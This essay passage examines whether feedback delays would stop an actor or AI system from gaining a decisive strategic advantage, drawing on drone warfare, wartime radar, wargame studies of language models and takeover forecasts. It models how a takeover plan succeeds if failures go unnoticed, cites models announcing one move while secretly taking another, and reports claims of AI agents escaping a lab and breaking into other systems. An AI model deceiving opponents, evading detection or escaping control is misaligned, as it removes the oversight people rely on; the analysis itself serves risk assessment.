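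Extra copies of an AI are more useful for preparing moves than for testing them. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes parallel Russian factories that run competing design programmes for the Geran attack drone. A thousand AI designers could add many more designs, but all of them would face the same air defences, whose crews learn from each design they see.

### A second move that depends on the reply

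Suppose an army has jammed the enemy's radio-controlled drones. The enemy can respond by changing frequency or by controlling its drones through a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect. The army can add only one more defence. The table gives invented figures for the share of drones each possible defence would stop.

| Army's second move | Enemy changes frequency | Enemy switches to cable |
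|---|---|---|
| New jammers | 80% | 0% |
| Nets and interceptors | 30% | 60% |

If the army sees the opponent's reply before choosing its second defence, it stops either 80% or 60% of the drones, an average of 70% if both replies are equally likely. If it chooses before seeing the reply, its best option is nets and interceptors, which stop 45% on average. Waiting therefore raises the average by 25 percentage points, but the army has no second defence in the meantime.

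A good prediction could provide most of this benefit without the wait. If an AI system predicted the reply correctly 90% of the time, the army would stop 64.5% of the drones on average. But the enemy can try to mislead the system, for example by flying a few cable-controlled drones where the army is sure to see them and then changing frequency. If the army fell for this, it would buy nets and interceptors and stop 30% of the drones instead of 80%. The enemy may also not have decided how to respond yet, in which case the system has no plan to work out.

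### How quickly opponents have adapted

In June 1940 British scientists discovered that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets at night. By the time heavy raids on London began in September, Britain was jamming this system, called Knickebein. The Germans turned to a more precise one, X-Gerät, which guided the raid on Coventry on 14 November. British jammers failed that night because they transmitted the wrong audio tone. Engineers found the correct tone by examining a receiver from a crashed bomber.

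Early in 1941 the Germans brought in Y-Gerät, which measured a bomber's distance by sending a signal to the aircraft and back. The British rebroadcast the signal from a television transmitter in London. They kept the power low at first, so the Germans blamed their own equipment and didn't recognise the British response.

By May 1941, when most of the German bombers moved east, Britain had countered three systems in eleven months, an average of less than four months each. But the Germans had developed X-Gerät before the war, so the average reflects how quickly they could switch to another system, and inventing one would have taken longer.

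In Ukraine, new equipment has become obsolete much faster. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports how long new battlefield technologies lasted before something replaced them. The last row of the table is Molloy's estimate of how long an innovation cycle takes.

| Period | Length of cycle |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 7 months |
| 2023 | 5 to 6 months |
| 2024 | 3 to 4 months |
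| Early 2025 | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Mid-2026 | 1 week to about 3 months |

The range for 2026 is too wide to show whether the cycle is still getting shorter. Other estimates are similar. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the drone expert Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA found that the cycle of new drones and defences against them takes two weeks to three months. Breaking Defense quotes a British air commodore who put the time between versions at eight weeks. Most of these figures are experts' impressions, and they don't all measure the same thing.

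Software provides a more exact record. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences describes a Russian volunteer group's drone-control program. It was at version 5.2 in August 2024, and the tenth version came out almost a year later, or about one new main version every ten weeks. One change was a response to Ukrainian operators who had been faking the control signal to stop a drone's motors in mid-air.

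Equipment often takes longer to change. Molloy reports that drones can reach Ukrainian units six months after being ordered, and that the units' own technicians rebuild them because conditions have changed by then. Both sides used jamming from early in the war, but they only began deploying cable-controlled drones in 2024. Some delays are purely administrative. The Strategist describes a mobile drone-repair workshop that took nine months to certify, even though its inventors had written the certification criteria.

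AI could therefore shorten these cycles a lot if it helped both sides design equipment faster and get it to the front sooner. But even if a design took an hour instead of a month, its designers would still have to wait for the enemy to encounter it, understand it and produce a response.

### Waiting for Khrushchev

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both superpowers were waiting for messages as well as decisions. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a 3,000-word message. Maranzani, writing for the History Channel's website, says it took more than 12 hours to process, and a second message had arrived by then.

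Khrushchev's second message added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. According to *JFK: The Last Speech*, Khrushchev feared an invasion of Cuba, so the Soviet leadership broadcast the message on the radio instead of waiting for it to be translated and telegraphed. The next day, Kennedy answered another radio message before the official text had reached Washington (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

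The two governments later set up a hotline, and software could now translate such a message in seconds, but the 12 hours were a small part of the 13-day crisis. The US State Department's Office of the Historian says the leaders struggled throughout to understand each other's intentions, despite their many messages and perhaps because of them. Some of the waiting was also deliberate. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike partly to give Khrushchev time to back down, and a faster exchange would have left less time for that.

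### Can a simulated opponent stand in?

If a language model could play the enemy convincingly, a planner could go through thousands of exchanges in an afternoon. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulated similar teams.

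The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions. The models' choices also didn't change significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Failing to respond to such descriptions would be a serious fault in a model meant to imitate a particular leader.

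The experts and models never played each other, and a team's first move did not affect the situation it faced in its second. The study therefore shows which actions people and models prefer, but not whether a model can predict how a person would respond to a given move.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models respond to each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both players announced an action and secretly chose the one they would actually take.

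The models' past behaviour was sometimes a poor guide to their next move. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once nuclear weapons were involved, it usually went further than it had said it would. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games, partly because its opponents learned that it would hold back, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of them, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack. A rule that simulates accidents turned that attack into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack because of GPT-5.2's record of restraint.

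Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation. It may simply have changed its behaviour as the deadline approached. Payne accepts that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

No people took part in these games, and there is reason to doubt that people would have played the same way. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Both sides made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, and the United States removed its own from Turkey the following April.

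Different simulations also give very different results. Each of Payne's three models used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64% of its games. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight leading models on scenarios written by experts and found that they almost always avoided using nuclear weapons, though they threatened to use them far more often. The studies used different models and formats, so both may be accurate about what they tested, but neither shows whether a human government would act more like Payne's models or the benchmark's. The benchmark also found that models' answers often changed when researchers repeated the same scenario.

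Researchers usually check simulated people against real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists examples, including simulations of economic games and of 70 survey experiments. For a survey, researchers can compare the model's answers with those of thousands of people. A planner has no such data on how a particular leader would respond to a move that nobody has made before, so the simulation gap is hard to measure. A model that is right about the average expert may be wrong about this leader, who can also widen the gap by deliberately being unpredictable.

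Simulation works better for the enemy's equipment than for its decisions. Once British engineers had a captured receiver, they could test how it responded to jamming without waiting for another raid. Planners can also use simulated players to find enemy responses they have missed, even if they can't use them to estimate how likely those responses are.

### Planning without the reply

A planner can avoid waiting for a reply by making a surprise move that achieves its purpose before the enemy can respond. But surprise requires secrecy, and keeping a method secret can mean not using it. By 1942 Britain knew that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft could blind German radar. Britain didn't use them for more than a year because it feared Germany would copy the idea, so its bombers flew without this protection. Germany had discovered the same technique and was keeping it secret for the same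 reason.

British bombers first dropped the foil over Hamburg in July 1943, with great success, but the surprise worked for only a few months. German fighter crews changed their tactics within weeks, and by early 1944 many had a new radar that the foil did not affect. The British then waited even longer, until July 1944, to learn how that radar worked, and they learned it because a German crew landed at a British airfield by mistake.

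Secrecy also prevents the most realistic test, which is using a new weapon against the enemy. That would reveal the weapon, so an army has to rely on simulations and exercises until it needs the weapon in combat.

Another option is to choose a move that does reasonably well against every reply. In the invented example, the army could spend 27% of its money on jammers and the rest on nets and interceptors. If each defence works in proportion to what the army spends on it, this mixture stops about 44% of the drones whichever reply the enemy chooses. The army doesn't have to wait, and the enemy gains nothing by bluffing. But 44% is much less than the 80% or 60% the army could stop by waiting for the reply.

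Cable-controlled drones are a real example of a move meant to work against any reply, because they work however the enemy changes its jamming. In return, operators accept limits on range, height and manoeuvrability, according to Sweijs and colleagues. The cables also get tangled. Planners can only check a move against the replies they have thought of, and the enemy can respond to these drones with something other than jamming. Both sides now use interceptors against them, and soldiers also rely on nets and shotguns.

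A planner can also prepare an answer to each likely reply in advance. This removes most of the delay after the reply, though it doesn't make the reply come sooner. Russia was partly prepared in this way when SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network on 1 February 2026. Since late 2025, Russian forces had been developing other ways to control drones at long range, such as networks that pass signals from one radio to another. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit distant supply routes, but was unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front.

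Preparing for several replies means paying for equipment that may never be used. In the example, buying both defences in full would double the cost, and the number of plans multiplies with every further move. AI can write the plans cheaply, but somebody still has to build the equipment, and the enemy may notice the preparations. Equipment also goes out of date in storage. If new technology lasts only four to six weeks, a stockpile built six months before the army needs it may be several generations old by then.

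It can be cheaper to prepare equipment that is easy to change. Molloy reports that modern drones can operate on 11 or 12 frequency bands, so an operator whose signal is jammed can switch bands without waiting for a new drone. The enemy then has to find the new band, but may need only a suitable receiver to do so.

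## Would these delays prevent a decisive strategic advantage?

Waiting slows the leader in an AI race, but it also slows everyone chasing the leader. If both sides need two years to build a factory, the wait alone doesn't help either of them catch up. What matters is how much the leader can do before the others draw level, and this depends on how many rounds fit into its lead:

$$\text{lead in rounds} = \frac{\text{lead in time}}{\text{duration of one round}}$$

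The table applies this to a lead of six months.

| Kind of round | Duration | Rounds in a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Software experiment | 1 day | About 180 |
| Enzyme experiment | 10 days | About 18 |
| Large training run | 3 months | 2 |
| Factory project | 2 years | 0.25 |

A company six months ahead in software, getting one result a day, could learn from 180 results, one after another, before its rival had any. A state six months ahead in building a factory that takes two years would be a quarter of the way through when its rival broke ground, and the factory would have produced nothing. Once finished, the factory would run for six months before the rival's opened. This lead would be decisive only if the factory could make something decisive in that time.

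The ratio doesn't measure how much progress each round produces. Two training runs may improve an AI system more than 180 small experiments do, so the ratio is most useful for comparing actors doing the same kind of work.

### How a lead shrinks or grows

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a short lead could be enough even if AI progress is gradual. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks a great power 30 years ahead of all the others could have taken over the world. If AI brings progress 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much.

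Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In the 2019 post, he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company is hoarding three years' worth of discoveries. If published research then makes everyone ten times as productive, a rival can rediscover them all in less than four months.

Kokotajlo compares the two companies to cars accelerating onto a motorway. A car that enters the ramp three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead, while the distance between the cars grows. But if a wind pushing both cars provides 90% of the acceleration, the gap in time shrinks greatly. The leader therefore keeps its lead only if it produces a large share of the progress itself. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough.

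Fixed delays limit how far one company can get ahead of another. Suppose two companies follow the same path, but one starts six months earlier. Each company's first round takes three months, and each round makes the next one 20% shorter.

| Months since the leader started | Rounds the leader has finished | Rounds the rival has finished | Lead in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
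| 14 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The leader is always six months ahead, but its lead in rounds more than quadruples. By month 14 the leader's rounds take only six days. If some physical process made every round take at least a month, both sides would eventually complete one round a month and the lead would settle at six rounds.

Rivals can also copy the leader, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why this is hard to prevent. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model, the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems, and anyone who obtains a new chip or robot can take it apart. But copying a design saves only the research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb, partly because it had to find uranium and build reactors.

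A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that people leak, spy and copy at an ordinary human pace. If a rival takes a year to copy a technology while the leader progresses at 100 times the normal speed, the copy will be out of date by what used to be a century of progress. This applies to human spies, but a rival with capable AI could probably copy faster too.

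A leader also has to overcome the weapons its rivals already have. Suppose a rival has 10,000 weapons and each of the leader's new ones is worth ten of those. The leader would need 1,000 to match the rival's stock. If its factories can make 100 a month, that would take ten months, which is longer than a six-month lead. A qualitatively different weapon might make the old stock irrelevant, as Shulman's argument about disarming a nuclear power assumes, but the leader would still need enough of the new weapons to act before the rival responded.

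### One fast route may be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some waits are unavoidable, but argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a superhuman reasoner "considers alternative pathways" and is good at finding them. An AI system that wanted power could choose whatever route involved the least waiting, and wouldn't have to cure dementia or build a particle collider.

On this view, average delays across science are misleading. Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, makes a similar point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. She says AI will take a long time to replace every job, because that depends on the most cautious adopters. She is more interested in where the first explosive consequences might appear, especially from harmful uses, which regulation and customers' preferences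 do less to slow down.

Suppose there are ten independent routes to dominance, each with a 10% chance of being workable within a year. An analyst who examined any single route would correctly call it unlikely, but the chance that at least one is workable is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The chance depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. If all ten need the same missing technology, such as capable robots, it may be close to 10%. A planner also has to identify the workable route in advance. Suppose all ten would actually take 24 months, but the planner's estimates are off by up to a year in either direction. The shortest estimate will then be about 14 months on average. The planner will pick that route, and it will still take 24 months, just as a search for the best design tends to pick one whose performance the simulator overestimates.

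The other weakness is that a planner often avoids waiting by skipping tests. If a route has ten untested steps and each is 90% likely to work, the chance that all ten work is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and testing a step raises its reliability from 90% to 99% but takes a month. The tests have to happen in sequence, and the steps themselves take no time. Testing every step gives the plan a 90% chance of success but takes ten months. A planner with a six-month lead can test only six steps, which lowers the chance to about 62%. Fast routes could still succeed, since better reasoning could raise the untested steps above 90% and some tests could run in parallel. But a planner can't assume that the route with the shortest waits is as reliable as the others.

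A cautious planner might not accept a 35% chance, but one that expected to be overtaken by a rival or shut down by its developers might accept it.

### Limits outside the AI system

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades however fast AI methods improve. Inventing a method is only the first of several stages, each with its own speed limit. Companies then have to turn the method into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change.

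Some of these limits come from the need for feedback. Narayanan says in the conversation with Cotra that AI systems often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations, which is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. His slides for the World Bank give the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter adds that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. An AI system can't remove limits like these by improving its own design.

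Narayanan also doubts that running a successful company is a fixed ability that AI could acquire, because success means having an edge over competitors. If everyone has the same AI, nobody gains an edge from it. This is a good argument if companies sell their best models to anyone, but it doesn't apply to a leader that keeps its best model to itself, which is the case that matters for a decisive advantage.

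Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September, he wrote that even this wouldn't necessarily lead to superintelligence, because "The bottlenecks are external." But he also warned that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could upset the balance of control between people and AI, and called it a better target for regulation than computing power.

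The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will enter such a loop within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. The group includes Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps confirm they still disagree about speed. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement.

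Opinion about the software loop has moved quickly. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, partly because automated research could fit so much progress into one year (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). In a debate published two weeks later, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil, who was more sceptical, gave about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

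In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI have come to expect very capable systems soon, but think these systems will take a long time to change the physical world. Cotra suggests asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make each year once AI did all the intellectual work. The answer depends on the waits in those fields, and success in software is weak evidence of how long those waits are.

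*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a model that shows how much slow real-world feedback might matter, even for AI research. The model forecasts that AI will outperform the best human experts in June 2027 if it gets better at judging which results will be useful in practice as quickly as it gets better at judging which will hold up at large scale. If it learns to judge practical usefulness only a sixth as fast, the forecast moves to February 2029. The sixfold difference is an assumption, so the dates are only illustrative. But a 20-month delay for everyone wouldn't by itself help the second-placed company catch the first.

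Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that new technology spreads slowly through an economy, but an actor seeking dominance doesn't need AI to spread that far. An army could use a new system before hospitals, courts or its rivals had adopted it. Their argument about feedback is more relevant, because even a single secretive actor has to learn how its plan works in the real world.

### A slow start can still end in dominance

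Forethought expects physical production to lag behind software, but argues in *The Industrial Explosion* that a fast enough expansion could still give the leading country a decisive economic and military advantage. A country six months ahead of its rival on the same path would have 1.4 times as many robots if the number doubled every year, and 64 times as many if it doubled every month.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought asks whether a country could become dominant in this way without attacking anyone. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy twice the size of another stays twice the size. If larger economies grow faster, the gap widens. The essay illustrates this with

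$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Take two economies that start with 60% and 40% of world output, and let the larger one initially grow by 10% a year. It starts 1.5 times as big as the other. After nine years it is 6 times as big, and after 9.9 years it is 51 times as big. After ten years the formula gives it infinite output, so the formula has to fail before then, but the leader could be dominant by that time.

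The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To prevent this, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, that AI could raise the US share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

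Forethought is more convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. For example, American AI systems would tell German workers how to make robots in German factories, and the robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would cost its own companies a lot of money.

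The type of growth also affects who could dominate. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also required better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it required new factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, would gain influence. Long physical delays therefore tend to spread power more widely, at least at first.

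### Comparing the routes

A route can't go faster than its slowest necessary loop. The table compares five broad routes, with rough durations.

| Route | Slowest necessary loop | Rounds in a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | About 2, plus many smaller improvements |
| Persuasion | People and institutions changing their minds: days to years | From many to none |
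| Existing infrastructure | Gaining access or cooperation: days to months | Several, if access comes quickly |
| New weapons | Testing, then producing in quantity: months to years | A few at most |
| New industry | Building factories: a year or more | Less than 1 |

Software has the shortest loop, but better software doesn't move anything in the physical world. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review writes that a software advantage "has to cash out in non-software capability eventually". The speed of software progress therefore matters mainly for how well the leader can follow one of the other routes.

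Persuasion could give an actor control of things that already exist. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology, rather than fighting it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replies that evolution had no particular reason to bring human abilities close to the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools, including AI, as well as biology. Even a brilliant persuader has to wait for people to talk to each other, and some decisions have to wait for an election.

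An actor could also use existing equipment and workers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines 50 million AI "geniuses" who can take ten mental actions for each one of ours. He thinks they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to, and calls their lack of bodies the best counterargument. He replies that they could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or build new ones, and that people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. But thinking faster would be little help when they had to wait for a delivery.

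Forethought guesses that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing existing workers, including office workers who would switch to manual jobs. With cameras and microphones on every worker, AI could give each one instant advice and coordinate whole factories. This wouldn't require new robots, so an actor wouldn't have to wait for robot factories. But workers would have to cooperate, and changing how millions of people work is the kind of adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

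Delays in testing and manufacturing affect new weapons and new industry much more. A six-month lead is too short for a state to build a new industrial base from today's factories, though such a lead could matter later if production were doubling every few weeks. A state could get new weapons sooner by converting factories it already has, provided the design works without many rounds of testing.

Physical delays are strong evidence against an actor suddenly becoming dominant by building new industry, but much weaker evidence against one doing so by taking control of existing institutions and equipment. How well AI could take control of them depends more on how people respond and how secure their systems are than on how fast laboratories or factories work.

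### Time to notice

Delay gives defenders time, but they can use only what remains after they notice the threat:

$$\text{time to act} = \text{duration of the route} - \text{time before anyone notices}$$

Defenders who notice a two-year factory project after six months have 18 months to respond, but if they notice a three-month effort after two months, they have one month, which is too short for most legislation. Factories and large shipments are also easier to see from outside than work inside a data centre.

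The plan's chance of success also depends on whether anyone is watching. The 35% figure in the ten-step example assumes that a single failure ends the plan. If nobody notices a failure, the planner can usually try again, and ten one-week steps would then take about eleven weeks on average. The table shows the chance of completing all ten steps if the planner keeps trying until it succeeds or somebody stops it.

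| Chance that a failed attempt leads someone to stop the plan | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 35% |

So untested steps are a serious obstacle mainly when someone can detect failures and respond to them. Some failures can't be undone even if nobody sees them, and accounting for these would lower all but the last of these figures.

The record from 2026 is discouraging. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares (posting as So8res) and Sabien (2026) say AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By their account, the agents were breaking into other companies' systems by July, and OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of that month. That is a delay of at least two months, or about 60 one-day rounds. All three are campaigning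 against the development of superhuman AI, and the disclosure date doesn't show when OpenAI first noticed the problem. But governments and other companies couldn't prepare for something they hadn't heard about.

Cotra's main worry is that AI companies will use their best systems almost entirely for their own research, leaving people outside with little warning before the effects reach them. One remedy would be to require companies to report how they use AI internally, including whether it leads teams or moves large sums of money. Narayanan disagrees with Cotra about the speed of AI, but he told her that he strongly supports such transparency and that evidence of AI systems rapidly gaining that kind of authority would substantially change his views.

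Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473* a strategy from the research organisation RAND for the United States to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, including the computing power behind it. RAND also recommends "break-glass" plans, which a government prepares before a crisis so that it doesn't lose time designing a response. Defences may also have to be automatic. In a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in 2016, AI systems had to defend computers against other AI systems within seconds. Narayanan regrets that nobody has repeated the competition.

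In 2014, Christiano saw little reason to think AI was exceptional unless its capabilities changed very fast. He now expects very rapid progress soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right about the timing, a monitoring system that takes a year to set up would come too late.
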